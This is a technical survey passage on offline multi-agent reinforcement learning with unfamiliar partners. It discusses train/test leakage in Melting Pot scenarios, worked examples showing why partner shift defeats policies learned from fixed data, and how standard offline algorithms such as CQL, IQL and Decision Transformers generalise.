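A split can leak information about the test partners, most simply when the same bots appear in both training and test scenarios. In Commons Harvest: Closed, where players guard rooms full of apples, scenarios 2 and 3 have the same background population, but the focal players are the minority in one and the majority in the other. An agent trained on one and tested on the other would therefore meet the same partners in different numbers. To prevent this, designers can list the bots in every scenario, link any two scenarios that share a bot, and keep each linked group entirely in training or entirely in the test.

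Bots with different names can also be closely related. Several Collaborative Cooking maps have one scenario with a skilled chef and another with a less skilled apprentice, which is the same bot saved earlier in training. An agent that has seen the apprentice has probably seen some of the chef's habits. Bots trained together may also share conventions. Designers can record where each bot came from and put all versions from one training run on the same side of the split.

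This remedy would be too strict for some purposes. For example, the Clean Up bots that wait for two and three cleaners could share a trained network and differ only in the scripts that steer it. The remedy would then rule out the worked split above, even though the bots' close relation makes the change in threshold easy to isolate. The experimenter can reasonably use these bots, but should describe the result as generalisation to a new threshold, because the partner's way of moving and cleaning would be familiar.

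Leakage through the behaviour policy is harder to spot. Suppose the designers train one agent with all the Clean Up bots and use it to make recordings in scenario 4 alone. The agent may always send three cleaners because it once practised with the bot that requires three. The recordings would contain no test partner, yet an algorithm that copied them would do well in scenario 6. Designers can prevent this by training the recorded players only with partners from the training scenarios. They can also run the behaviour policy in the test scenario. If it does well there, copying may explain the learner's success.

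Researchers also leak information if they use test scores to choose settings such as the learning rate or the length of training. Agapiou and colleagues tuned with the scores of exploiters, which train in the test scenarios, and not with generalisation scores. Their tuning therefore drew on some test partners, but only to see how well an algorithm could learn against them directly.

The usual remedy is to compare settings on a third group of scenarios, separate from both training and test. In the Clean Up example, researchers could use scenarios 0 to 3 for this, but not 5 and 7, which share the test bot's strategy. Even this approach is not strictly offline, because comparing policies by letting them play requires live interaction. Under the strictest version, researchers would fix the settings in advance or choose them from the training recordings alone.

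Melting Pot's bots are also publicly available, so anyone can train with them. Agapiou and colleagues forbid training on the test set, but they have to trust people to obey. New scenarios, like those in the 2023 Melting Pot contest, reduce the risk that someone has already trained on them.

### Dividing by scenario, by agent or by behaviour

Splitting by scenario number is easiest, but the same bot can then appear in both training and test scenarios unless the designers check for it. Splitting by individual bot prevents this, though different bots may still behave alike. In Coins, for example, the partner in scenario 0 is either a bot that always cooperates or one that always defects. Scenario 5 has only cooperators and scenario 6 only defectors. Even if the designers trained every bot separately, an agent that learned from recordings of scenario 0 would already have seen the behaviour it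 meets in scenarios 5 and 6.

Dividing by type of behaviour avoids this problem. In Clean Up, an experimenter could train on scenarios 0 to 3, where the bots follow fixed habits, and hold out all the reciprocators in 4 to 8. This would be a larger social change than a new threshold but harder to interpret, because no reciprocator scenario matches any of scenarios 0 to 3 in its numbers of focal and background players.

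Coins makes it possible to hold the numbers fixed, but the split may then be unfair. Ignoring coin colour is the best response to both the pure cooperators and the pure defectors in scenarios 5 and 6, so an agent trained only on those recordings could learn to take its partner's coins. If the test used the reciprocators in scenarios 1 to 4, the agent would be punished for behaviour that its training data supported, and its low score would be little evidence of which algorithm was better. A useful split needs to leave some evidence in the training data from which an agent could work out how to treat the new partners.

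Sorting bots into behavioural types also requires judgement. The bot in scenario 8 could count as the same type as the one in scenario 4, because both respond to two cleaners, or as a different type, because it starts out generous. Designers can make this choice less arbitrary by measuring the bots' behaviour. In Clean Up, they could place each bot with $k$ scripted cleaners, vary $k$ from 0 to 6, and record how often the bot cleans. The altruist's curve would stay high and the free-rider's would stay at zero, while the two reciprocators' curves would rise at different values of $k$. The distance between training and test curves would then give a rough measure of how new the test partners are. Turn-takers would need a separate measurement over time, since their behaviour depends on time rather than on $k$.

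Some researchers also change the game. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) draws its mixed-motive training and validation environments from six Melting Pot games, including Clean Up, Stag Hunt and Chicken. An agent that moves between these games faces new rules and rewards as well as new partners, so its score does not measure social generalisation alone.

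### Were earlier recordings only cooperative?

*Molten Pot* justifies its new benchmark partly by claiming in its abstract that existing multi-agent benchmarks "focus exclusively on fully cooperative settings with fixed background agents". The claim fits the best-known collection, OG-MARL, which Formanek and colleagues built for cooperative teams. Its repository now also holds the datasets from the 2024 standardisation project, along with tools for analysing them and guidelines for making new ones. The claim also fits the more recent *MangoBench*, presented at CVPR in 2026, which covers three environments and describes itself as fully cooperative. *MangoBench* tests whether teams can reach new goals, rather than whether they can play with new partners.

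Hokoff, a set of recordings from Honor of Kings, is a counterexample if the claim is taken literally. Qu and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the game's maker, Tencent, took the data from this commercial game, in which opposing teams fight each other. Teammates share an interest in winning, but their opponents want them to lose, so the game as a whole is not fully cooperative. Qu and colleagues tested single-agent and multi-agent offline algorithms on the data and found that existing methods could not handle the complexity of the tasks.

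Still, Hokoff doesn't help much with the problem in Clean Up. Players in a team battle know who their allies and enemies are, but in Clean Up the same partner can be helpful or harmful depending on whether it cleans, and the agent has to find out which.

Researchers had also begun to study offline methods for mixed-motive games, so the word "exclusively" is too strong. In *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Wellman (2026) use a fixed dataset to look for equilibria, which are combinations of strategies from which no player would gain by switching alone. They note that a dataset may cover too little of a game for anyone to verify a proposed equilibrium. Their paper contributes a method rather than a shared set of recordings, and *Molten Pot* still addresses a shortage of recorded mixed-motive play for comparing algorithms.

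## Why does a change of partner harm a policy learned from fixed data?

An offline learner judges an action by what followed it in the recordings, but the partners caused part of what followed. In Clean Up, staying in the orchard is a good choice only while somebody else cleans the river.

### How partners become part of the environment

Recall that the agent experiences $P_g(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, averaged over the actions $b$ that its partner might choose. Its expected reward is an average of the same kind:

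$$r_g(s, a) = \sum_b g(b \mid s)\, r(s, a, b).$$

As long as $g$ stays fixed, the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) defines the best response to a partner as the optimal policy in this problem.

A new partner can change the agent's rewards as well as what happens next. In Clean Up, an apple is worth one point whoever cleans the river, so a new partner only affects how many apples grow. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the reward for cooperating depends directly on what the partner does.

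Both averages assume that the partner's choice depends only on the current state. If the partner remembers earlier events, the state has to include its memory. For tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action, the state needs to include only that action.

A small example from Jiang and Lu (2021), in *Offline Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shows how little a partner has to change before the agent's best action changes too. Two players share the following payoff:

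| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 1 | 5 |
| Agent plays B | 6 | 1 |

In the recordings, the partner plays A 40% of the time. Playing A is worth $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 5 = 3.4$ to the agent and playing B is worth 3.0, so the agent learns to play A. With a new partner that plays A half the time, A is worth 3.0 and B is worth 3.5. The agent should now play B, but it can't learn this from its recordings. More recordings of the old partner would only make the estimates of 3.4 and 3.0 more precise.

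### Three shifts at once

A change of partner usually comes on top of two other differences between the recordings and the test. Write $\beta$ for the behaviour policy, $\pi$ for the learned policy, $g$ for the recorded partners and $g'$ for the new ones. The share of steps in which the game is in state $s$, the agent does $a$ and the game moves to $s'$ is

$$\underbrace{d_{\beta, g}(s)\;\beta(a \mid s)\;P_g(s' \mid s, a)}_{\text{in the recordings}} \qquad \underbrace{d_{\pi, g'}(s)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;P_{g'}(s' \mid s, a)}_{\text{in the test}}$$

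where $d$ is the share of time that the game spends in each state. All three factors can change.

The change from $\beta$ to $\pi$ is a shift in actions. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions, because an agent can only improve on the recorded player by acting differently. The recordings may contain few or no examples of these different actions.

The change in $d$ is a shift in the situations the agent meets. One unusual action can take the agent somewhere the recorded player never went, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns by copying perfect examples and errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in familiar situations. Over $H$ steps, its expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to $H^2\varepsilon$. If a teacher could also correct it in the situations it reaches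 by itself, the number would grow only in proportion to $H\varepsilon$. With 1,000 steps and an error probability of one in 100,000, $H^2\varepsilon$ is 10 and $H\varepsilon$ is 0.01. New partners add to this shift even if the agent behaves exactly like the recorded player, because free-riders let the river get dirty.

The change from $P_g$ to $P_{g'}$ is the partner shift. It does not arise in standard offline tests, where the agent is tested in the same environment that produced its recordings. Jiang and Lu note that in such a stationary environment, a large enough dataset makes the difference between the recorded and actual consequences of actions negligible. They study teams whose members learn separately, where the difference remains because teammates no longer behave as they did in the recordings.

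The usual remedy for the shifts in actions and situations is to keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, but this does not help with the partner shift. For example, a perfect copy of a recorded player who never left the orchard would take no unfamiliar actions, but it would still run out of apples if its new partners were free-riders.

### How much can a small change cost?

To check whether partners who behave almost like the recorded ones do little harm, we can work out how much they can change the value of a fixed policy.

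Suppose every reward lies between 0 and $R$, and a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. A policy's value then lies between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$. In any state, the total-variation distance between the two partners' choices is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest such distance across all states. If one partner cleans with probability 0.5 and the other with 0.6, the distance is 0.1.

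Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference in value that the change of partner can cause. The immediate reward changes by at most $R\varepsilon$. The probabilities of the next states also change by at most $\varepsilon$, and since no state is worth more than $R/(1-\gamma)$, this costs at most $\gamma\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma)$. From the next state onwards the difference is again at most $\Delta$, discounted once. Therefore

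$$\Delta \le R\varepsilon + \frac{\gamma R \varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\Delta, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{R\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 1,000. The highest possible value is 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. It guarantees a loss of at most 10 only if the partners' choices differ by no more than 0.001.

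A better proof would not help much, because a small change in the partner's behaviour can cause a large loss. Suppose a game gives 1 point per step, with a discount factor of 0.99, until the partner presses a button that stops all rewards for good. The old partner never presses it, so the game is worth 100 points. The new partner presses it with probability 0.1 at each step, which reduces the value to $0.9/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.9)$, or about 8. The agent loses about 92 points even though the two partners act alike nine times out of ten. If the button only cancelled the reward for that one step, the loss would be 10. The loss therefore depends largely on whether a partner's actions have lasting effects, as they do when pollution builds up in Clean Up.

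The loss also depends on the agent's own policy. The bound still holds if $\varepsilon$ is averaged over the states that the policy visits with its old partners, weighted by how often and how soon it visits them. A policy that stays in states where old and new partners act alike therefore loses nothing when its partners change.

### When the new partner can react

A ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma shows what happens when a policy leaves such situations. The payoffs match Melting Pot's version (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 0 for a lone cooperator), except that a lone defector gets 5 points instead of 4.

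Suppose that half the recorded partners always cooperate and half always defect. To favour the learner, suppose also that the recorded player chose its actions at random in so many games that every possible sequence of its moves appears. The learner can then work out, without guessing, that the best policy for these partners is to defect in every round, which earns 50 points against the cooperators and 10 against the defectors.

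Now the agent meets tit-for-tat. It earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. It could have earned 32 by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last. The recordings covered every action the agent could take, but they contained no evidence that a partner can react.

The table compares three policies. It also includes a harsher partner, grim trigger, which always defects once the other player has defected, like the retaliating bots in Melting Pot's version.

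| Agent's policy | Always cooperates | Always defects | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Defect once to see what happens, then adapt | 48 | 10 | 31 | 12 |
| Cooperate until the partner defects, and defect in the last round | 32 | 9 | 32 | 32 |
| Best possible | 50 | 10 | 32 | 32 |

The policy of defecting once comes within two points of the best possible score against the first three partners. A zero-shot test allows such a policy, but the recorded partners give a learner no reason to choose it, because it averages 29 points with them and always defecting averages 30. The cooperative policy averages only 20.5. An effective algorithm will therefore pick always defecting, which fails against tit-for-tat.

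Recordings of reactive partners do not help if the learner treats the partner's recorded actions as fixed. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are recorded cooperating for all ten rounds. If we replace one player's moves with defections and leave the other's as they are, we calculate 50 points for the defector, but it would really score 14 because its partner would start defecting in the second round.

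The theory of repeated games calls this measure external regret, the difference between what a player earned and what the best fixed alternative would have earned if the other players' actions had stayed the same. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, show why it is a poor measure of tit-for-tat. In their version of the game, two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 per round while two defectors earn 0.2, yet the tit-for-tat players have a large external regret and the defectors have none.

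Policy regret instead compares what the player earned with what it would have earned by playing differently, given how the others would have responded. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, 2018) describes settings where any sequence of play that does well by one measure must do badly by the other. This conflict disappears if the opponent is also pursuing its own interest with a suitable learning algorithm.

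Most offline reinforcement learning methods track an action's consequences from one step to the next, so in principle they can learn that defection brings retaliation, but only if the recordings include someone defecting against a partner who retaliates.

### Why no algorithm can guarantee transfer

Changing the algorithm would not solve the learner's problem in this example. Suppose the learner trains on the same recordings as before, but the test partner may be either an unconditional cooperator or grim trigger. The data are identical in both cases, so the algorithm has to produce the same policy for both.

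Until the agent first defects, the two partners also behave identically. If it first defects in round $k$, it can earn at most $52 - 2k$ points against the cooperator and $12 + 2k$ against grim trigger. These add up to 64 for every $k$, whereas the best possible scores add up to $50 + 32 = 82$. Every policy therefore loses at least 18 points across the two tests, and at least 9 in one of them. Choosing at random when to defect doesn't change this, and an agent that never defects does worse.

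Statisticians call this non-identifiability: the data are equally consistent with two possibilities that require different decisions. Cui and Du prove a similar result for recordings of two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In their example, each player has two actions, and the row player receives the following payoffs from the column player:

| | Column player plays 1 | Column player plays 2 |
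|---|---|---|
| Row player plays 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row player plays 2 | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The recordings contain all four combinations except the one in the bottom-left corner. If the missing payoff is 0, the equilibrium is for both players to choose action 1, but if it is 1, both should choose action 2. No amount of data on the other three combinations can show which game is being played. When a single agent learns alone, the recordings in theory only need to cover the best policy. Cui and Du show that in a game between rivals, the data must cover each player's equilibrium strategy combined with everything the other player might do.

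Their result concerns missing information about payoffs, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma example the learner knows all the payoffs but lacks information about the partner. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that even the chance to learn during an endless game would not always solve that problem.

Grim trigger is an easy case for their argument, because one wrong move in the first round does permanent damage. They therefore also consider partners who forgive, meaning that an agent that commits to one action for long enough eventually earns what that action would have earned from the start. But the time this takes can keep growing. A partner that uses fictitious play, for example, responds to the average of everything the agent has done so far. If the agent spends 1,000 rounds on one action and then switches,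 the partner may take another 1,000 rounds to follow, and the agent may conclude too early that the switch was a mistake.

Loftin and Oliehoek show that for any learning algorithm, there is a forgiving partner against which the algorithm does worse than the best fixed action. In their game with ten actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the gap can come close to 0.32 per round, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

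An agent can guarantee itself some points without knowing anything about its partner. If it always defects, it earns at least 10 points against anyone, because it earns at least 1 in each round. In games of pure conflict, an equilibrium strategy gives the best such guarantee, so it is sensible to learn one if the recordings allow it. In a mixed-motive game the guarantee can be very low. Here it is 10 points, while the agent could have earned 32 against a tit-for-tat partner.

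### Assumptions that connect old partners with new ones

A stronger guarantee than this requires an assumption about how the test partners resemble the recorded ones. A common assumption is that they all belong to one family of types. *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships* (Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2019) describes each type by a list of numbers $\theta$ that determines the partner's behaviour and the agent's reward. The paper first proves that, when $\theta$ is unknown, there is no general limit to how badly a fixed policy can do if it uses only the current state and ignores the partner's past actions.

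They then add an assumption of smoothness, that partners with similar $\theta$ behave similarly and bring similar rewards. Under this assumption, an agent can use the best response to a type it knows when it meets a new type at distance $\delta$. Compared with the best response to the new type, it loses at most

$$\frac{c_r R\,\delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{I R\sqrt{2 c_b\,\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The constants $c_r$ and $c_b$ measure how quickly rewards and behaviour change with $\theta$. The partner's influence $I$ runs from 0, if its actions never affect the next state, to 1. The guarantee is reassuring when the partner has little influence, because the second term is then close to zero. Otherwise, guaranteeing a small loss requires a very small $\delta$. With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $I = 1$, $c_b = 1$ and rewards that do not depend on the type, a loss of at most 10 out of 100 requires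 $\delta$ to be no more than 0.0000005. If the types lay along a line of length 1, the agent would need about a million evenly spaced training partners and would also have to recognise the nearest one.

Smoothness isn't always plausible either. The Clean Up bots that wait for two or three other cleaners belong to one family, with the threshold as the type. But when exactly two others are cleaning, under the simplified rule one bot always cleans and the other never does, so the largest distance between their choices is 1. The bound is then useless, although the agents in the worked split lost only a fifth of their score. Results can be much better than the worst case, but it takes an experiment to find out whether they are.

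Other assumptions limit how partners react. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that a partner adapts rationally towards a shared goal, which would rule out many of the perverse partners in their proof but would not describe a free-rider. Liu and colleagues show that even a player that learns during play needs restrictions on its opponents' memory, and they also assume that players behave similarly after similar histories. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) assumes that an opponent responds only to the learner's last few policies. Limits on memory reduce how much there is to learn about each partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner that remembers only the last round can face five situations, including the opening move, while one that remembers ten rounds can face more than a million. But limits on memory do not by themselves make an unrecorded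 partner resemble a recorded one.

Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, recommend that every test state what changes, when it changes and how the agent may adapt. For recorded play, it would also help to state what the designers expect to stay the same. If only the reciprocity threshold changes, an agent that has seen several thresholds has some basis for expecting a new one, but an agent that has seen only unconditional partners does not.

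### When several learners answer the same recordings

An agent's focal partners also change when newly trained agents replace those in the recordings. Each agent may have learned its best response to the recorded teammates, but it then plays with others that have done the same.

Suppose that in recordings of Clean Up, whenever one focal player leaves the river, another takes its place. A learner could reasonably conclude that leaving the river does no harm. If copies of this learner fill all the focal places, they all leave and nobody takes over.

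The payoff table from Jiang and Lu shows the same problem in a one-move game. The agent learns to play A because its recorded partner usually plays B. The partner, training on recordings in which the agent plays A 80% of the time, values A at 2.0 and B at 4.2, so it learns to play B. Together they earn 5. They would earn 6 if the agent played B and the partner played A, but neither learner would earn more by switching alone.

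Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL*, call this approach "Best Response Under Data" and find that it can produce results much worse than second best. In one of their games, two players choose numbers $x$ and $y$ and share a reward of $xy$, which is high when both numbers are large in magnitude and have the same sign. Raising $x$ changes the reward in proportion to $y$, so a learner that relies on recorded teammates adjusts $x$ in proportion to the average recorded $y$, and $y$ in proportion to the average recorded $x$.

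The recordings covered the range from −1 to 1 evenly, but by chance the average $x$ was −0.02 and the average $y$ was 0.04. This was enough to push $x$ up and $y$ down, wherever training began. For example, if $x$ and $y$ both start at 0.5, the reward is 0.25. After 50 steps that each change $x$ by 0.04 and $y$ by −0.02, $x$ is 2.5, $y$ is −0.5 and the reward is −1.25. With live practice, the same algorithm eventually recovered because new games kept adding data on the players' current behaviour.

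More varied recordings can make this failure worse. In another game from Tilbury and colleagues, the best action for both players is about 0.61, which earns 0.56. Learners find it if every recorded action is exactly 0.61. If the recorded actions average 0.61 but have a standard deviation of 1, the formula from Tilbury and colleagues gives a learned action of about 0.24, which earns 0.15. *CODA* (2026) reports the same kind of failure with recordings that cover all the available actions, and concludes that coordination depends on more than coverage.

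Some methods try to make the recorded teammates resemble the current ones. Tilbury and colleagues train more often on recorded actions that are close to what the learners would do now, while *CODA* generates artificial data to match the learners' current policies. Jiang and Lu have each learner assume that its teammates will do better than they did in the recordings, which makes sense if the teammates are also learning to help. These corrections are possible because the designers train all the teammates and know how they are changing. The designers have no current policy to match for a held-out partner, and if that partner turns out to be a free-rider, assuming it will do better would make matters worse.

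## How do standard offline algorithms fare with held-out partners?

*Molten Pot* tests four offline algorithms and reports "clear limitations" in the social strategies they learn. Its abstract calls them representative but does not name them. In their work on unfamiliar game levels, Mediratta and colleagues tested members of four common families: behavioural cloning, conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning and return-conditioned sequence models. The algorithms in *Molten Pot* may well overlap with these families, each of which has its own weakness when the partners change.

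### Four ways to learn from recordings

Behavioural cloning ignores the rewards and copies the recorded player. Training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(h,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid h)\right],$$

where $h$ is everything the player has seen and done so far in the episode and $a$ is the action it took next. A clone never has to guess the results of actions that nobody tried. But it also has no way to tell the player's good actions from its bad ones, and it brings habits that suited the old partners to its games with the new ones.

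Pooling recordings mixes these habits. Suppose one recorded player heads for the river because its partners are free-riders, and another heads for the trees because its partners are generous. If the opening view is the same in both games, a clone trained on equal amounts of both will start towards the river half the time, regardless of its partners.

Conservative and implicit Q-learning do use the rewards. Both estimate $Q(h,a)$, the discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ after history $h$ and plays well from then on. Ordinary Q-learning moves this estimate towards

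$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h', a'),$$

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. An agent that learns live will try any action it overrates and soon correct the mistake. An offline learner cannot do this, and taking the maximum makes matters worse, because it favours whichever unrecorded action has the most inflated estimate.

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, counters this by adding a penalty to the training objective:

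$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(h,a)\sim D}\Big[\log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(h,a') - Q(h,a)\Big].$$

The first term is close to the highest estimate for any action, and the second is the estimate for the recorded action. Minimising the penalty lowers high estimates and raises the estimates for recorded actions, with a strength set by $\alpha$. For example, if eating and cleaning both have an estimate of 10 in a situation where the recorded player always ate, the penalty lowers the estimate for cleaning and raises the estimate for eating with equal strength, so the tie becomes a preference for eating.

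CQL's penalty on unrecorded actions is sensible if those actions are usually bad, but among free-riders the agent may need an unrecorded action. CQL also penalises only actions, and it applies no special penalty to one that appears often in the recordings, even if that action earns reward only while somebody else cleans the river.

Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, avoids estimating unrecorded actions at all. It fits a value $V(h)$ for each history by minimising

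$$\mathbb{E}_{(h,a)\sim D}\left[w\,\big(Q(h,a)-V(h)\big)^2\right],\qquad w = \begin{cases}\kappa & \text{if } Q(h,a) > V(h)\\ 1-\kappa & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If $\kappa$ is 0.5, $V$ is the average value of the recorded actions. A higher $\kappa$ moves $V$ towards the value of the best one. With two equally common actions worth 0 and 10, a $\kappa$ of 0.9 gives a $V$ of 9. IQL then trains $Q$ towards $r + \gamma V(h')$, with no maximum over untried actions, and clones the recorded player, giving more weight to actions whose $Q$ exceeds $V$. The resulting policy can only choose among actions the recorded player took, and it ranks them by how well they worked with the recorded partners.

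Return-conditioned sequence models treat play as a string of items to predict, much as a language model treats text. The best known is the Decision Transformer. During training, it sees the return that the player went on to earn in the rest of the recording, written $\hat R$, and learns to predict the player's action from that return and the history:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(h,a,\hat R)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid h, \hat R)\right].$$

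At test time, the experimenter sets a high target for $\hat R$, and the program subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives. The high target is meant to make a model trained on both good and bad play produce good play. In a social game, however, the return also depends on the partners.

### Why pooled recordings mislead

A simplified version of Clean Up, with invented numbers, shows how this goes wrong. An agent has to decide at the start of the game whether to eat or clean, before it can see what its partners are like. Half the games have generous partners and half have free-riders, and the agent's returns are as follows:

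| | Generous partners | Free-riders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Clean | 80 | 40 | 60 |

An agent that doesn't know its partners should clean. Suppose the recorded player chose at random, so the recordings contain all four combinations equally often. A return-conditioned model with a target of 100 will always eat, because the player ate in every recorded game with a return of 100. It averages 55, less than the 57.5 a plain clone averages by choosing at random, and it earns 10 if its partners are free-riders. With a target of 40 or 80, it would clean.

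More formally, write $k$ for the type of partner and $\beta$ for the behaviour policy. A perfectly trained model chooses actions with probability

$$\pi(a \mid h, \hat R)\;\propto\; \beta(a \mid h)\sum_k P(k \mid h, a)\,P(\hat R \mid h, a, k).$$

An action can therefore get a high probability because one type of partner makes the target return likely, even if the agent has no evidence that it is playing with that type. In effect, the model acts as if its partners were generous, because only generous partners make a return of 100 possible.

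Methods that estimate action values avoid this mistake here, because they average returns over both kinds of partner, and cleaning has the higher average. But they make a similar mistake if the recorded player knew more than the learner does. Suppose the player knew its partners in advance and chose correctly 90% of the time, eating with generous partners and cleaning among free-riders. The average return is then $0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 10 = 91$ after eating and $0.1 \times 80 + 0.9 \times 40 = 44$ after cleaning. Eating now looks about twice as good as cleaning, though the returns the learner can expect from each have not changed.

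| How the recorded player chose | Return-conditioned model, target 100 | Highest estimated value | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 55 | 60 | 57.5 |
| To suit its partners, 90% of the time | 55 | 55 | 57.5 |

Statisticians call this confounding. The type of partner influences both the recorded action and the return, so the learner attributes the partner's effect on the return to the action. Confounding does not arise if the recorded player had only the information in $h$, because its choice then gives no further information about its partners. It can arise when designers train a separate player for each scenario and pool the results without labels, since each player has in effect learned who its partners are.

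In a longer game, the agent would soon see whether anyone was cleaning, and a value-based method with a good memory could then tell the two cases apart. A return-conditioned model might still struggle, because its target would keep suggesting generous partners. Suppose the players who earned 100 with generous partners collected apples at a steady rate, so that they had 50 left to collect at half-time. An agent among free-riders that has collected five apples by then still has a target of 95. The shortage of apples suggests free-riders, while the target suggests partners more generous than any in the recordings, and the training data contain no examples of this combination.

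One fix is to measure returns relative to the average for each type of partner. In the example, eating becomes +10 with generous partners and −15 with free-riders, while cleaning becomes −10 and +15. A model with a target of +15 would clean, which is the right choice for an agent that doesn't know its partners. The training recordings would need labels for partner type, but the agent could play without them.

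Single-agent research has had the same problem with pooled data. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes how simply merging recordings from environments with different dynamics leads to poor policies. Recent methods estimate how much the dynamics differ, or filter out recordings that don't fit the environment where the agent will act. These methods need at least some recordings from that environment, which a zero-shot test with new partners doesn't provide.

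### What *Molten Pot* reports

The abstract of *Molten Pot* and the Cooperative AI Foundation's seminar announcement describe the results only in words. The announcement adds that existing algorithms may achieve high returns but often fail when social dynamics shift, and it calls the difference a significant "social robustness gap". Neither text gives a score for any setting, substrate or type of shift, the number of training runs, or the margin of error. Readers therefore cannot tell from them how large the loss is, or whether new roles do more damage than new reciprocity thresholds.

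The announcement doesn't define the gap either. The term most naturally means that agents score well with the partners in their recordings but worse in Setting 3, which would make it the same as the generalisation gap.

An offline algorithm may also earn high returns with familiar partners without learning much from the rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that, on many benchmark datasets, offline algorithms can produce good policies even when the recorded rewards are wrong, such as zero everywhere or with their signs reversed. An algorithm that stays close to the recorded actions can copy a skilled player's habits without learning their purpose. In Clean Up, such an agent might go to the river at the right moments without having learned that cleaning makes apples grow. A benchmark could check for this by training each algorithm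 a second time with all rewards set to zero. If the score in Setting 1 barely fell, the original score would be little evidence that the algorithm had learned from the rewards.

### New levels, with no partners involved

Offline methods also perform worse in single-player tests, so a loss in Setting 3 need not be entirely social. The main evidence comes from Mediratta and colleagues. In each of the 16 Procgen games, they trained an agent on 200 levels with PPO, a standard online algorithm, and recorded a million steps of its play. They then trained six offline methods on the recordings, used 50 other levels to choose settings, and tested the trained agents on 100 new levels. Besides the four families above, the six included a transformer that clones the recorded play without a target return, and BCQ, a Q-learning method that considers only actions the recorded player could plausibly have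 taken.

Averaged over five training runs, behavioural cloning did best among the offline methods on both the training levels and the new ones, but it still did worse than PPO on both. The Decision Transformer and the transformer clone nearly matched ordinary cloning on the training levels but fell well behind on the new ones. The transformer clone has no target return, so the problem here was probably the sequence models themselves rather than return-conditioning.

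The recordings came from an expert, which suits cloning. Offline reinforcement learning should have the advantage when some of the recorded play is poor, because it can use the rewards to pick out the good parts. Mediratta and colleagues therefore made a second set of recordings, half from the expert and half from an earlier version that scored half as much. Cloning still did best on both the training levels and new ones. Every method's score dropped by about the same amount on new levels, so cloning's lead there came from learning the training levels better.

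To check that their offline algorithms worked, Mediratta and colleagues also trained and tested them on one level at a time. With mixed recordings, offline reinforcement learning now matched or beat cloning on most games, as earlier research had found. The exception was Chaser, where most offline methods scored below the average in their recordings. Chaser has several moving characters whose actions the agent cannot predict, and Mediratta and colleagues suggest that learning such a game offline takes much more data. Melting Pot's partners are also hard to predict, so offline agents may have trouble even in Setting 1, where the partners stay the same.

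Adding training levels improved scores on new levels more than adding data from the same levels. Mediratta and colleagues raised the number of training levels from 200 to as many as 100,000 while keeping the recordings at a million steps. Scores on new levels rose considerably, while scores on the training levels changed little. When they instead kept the 200 levels and increased the recordings to ten million steps, both scores rose only slightly and the gap between them stayed about the same.

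In the first of these experiments, the recorded player changed along with the variety of the recordings. For each number of levels, Mediratta and colleagues trained a new PPO agent on those levels and recorded its play. The agent behind the most varied recordings had therefore practised on far more levels and may have been a better all-round player to copy. A million steps spread over 100,000 levels averages only ten per level, fewer than most games would take, so many of the levels can hardly have appeared in the recordings. Some of the improvement may have come from the player's wider experience. An experimenter could test this by training one player on all the levels and recording it on different numbers of them.

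The same pattern appeared in WebShop, a simulated shopping site where an agent must find a product that fits a written description. Mediratta and colleagues trained cloning, CQL and BCQ on 452 recordings of people shopping and tested them on 500 new descriptions. Cloning had the highest average score on both the training descriptions and the new ones. It also bought exactly the right product most often on new descriptions, though BCQ did so slightly more often on the training ones. With longer training, all three methods did much better on the training descriptions, but their scores on new ones began to fall.

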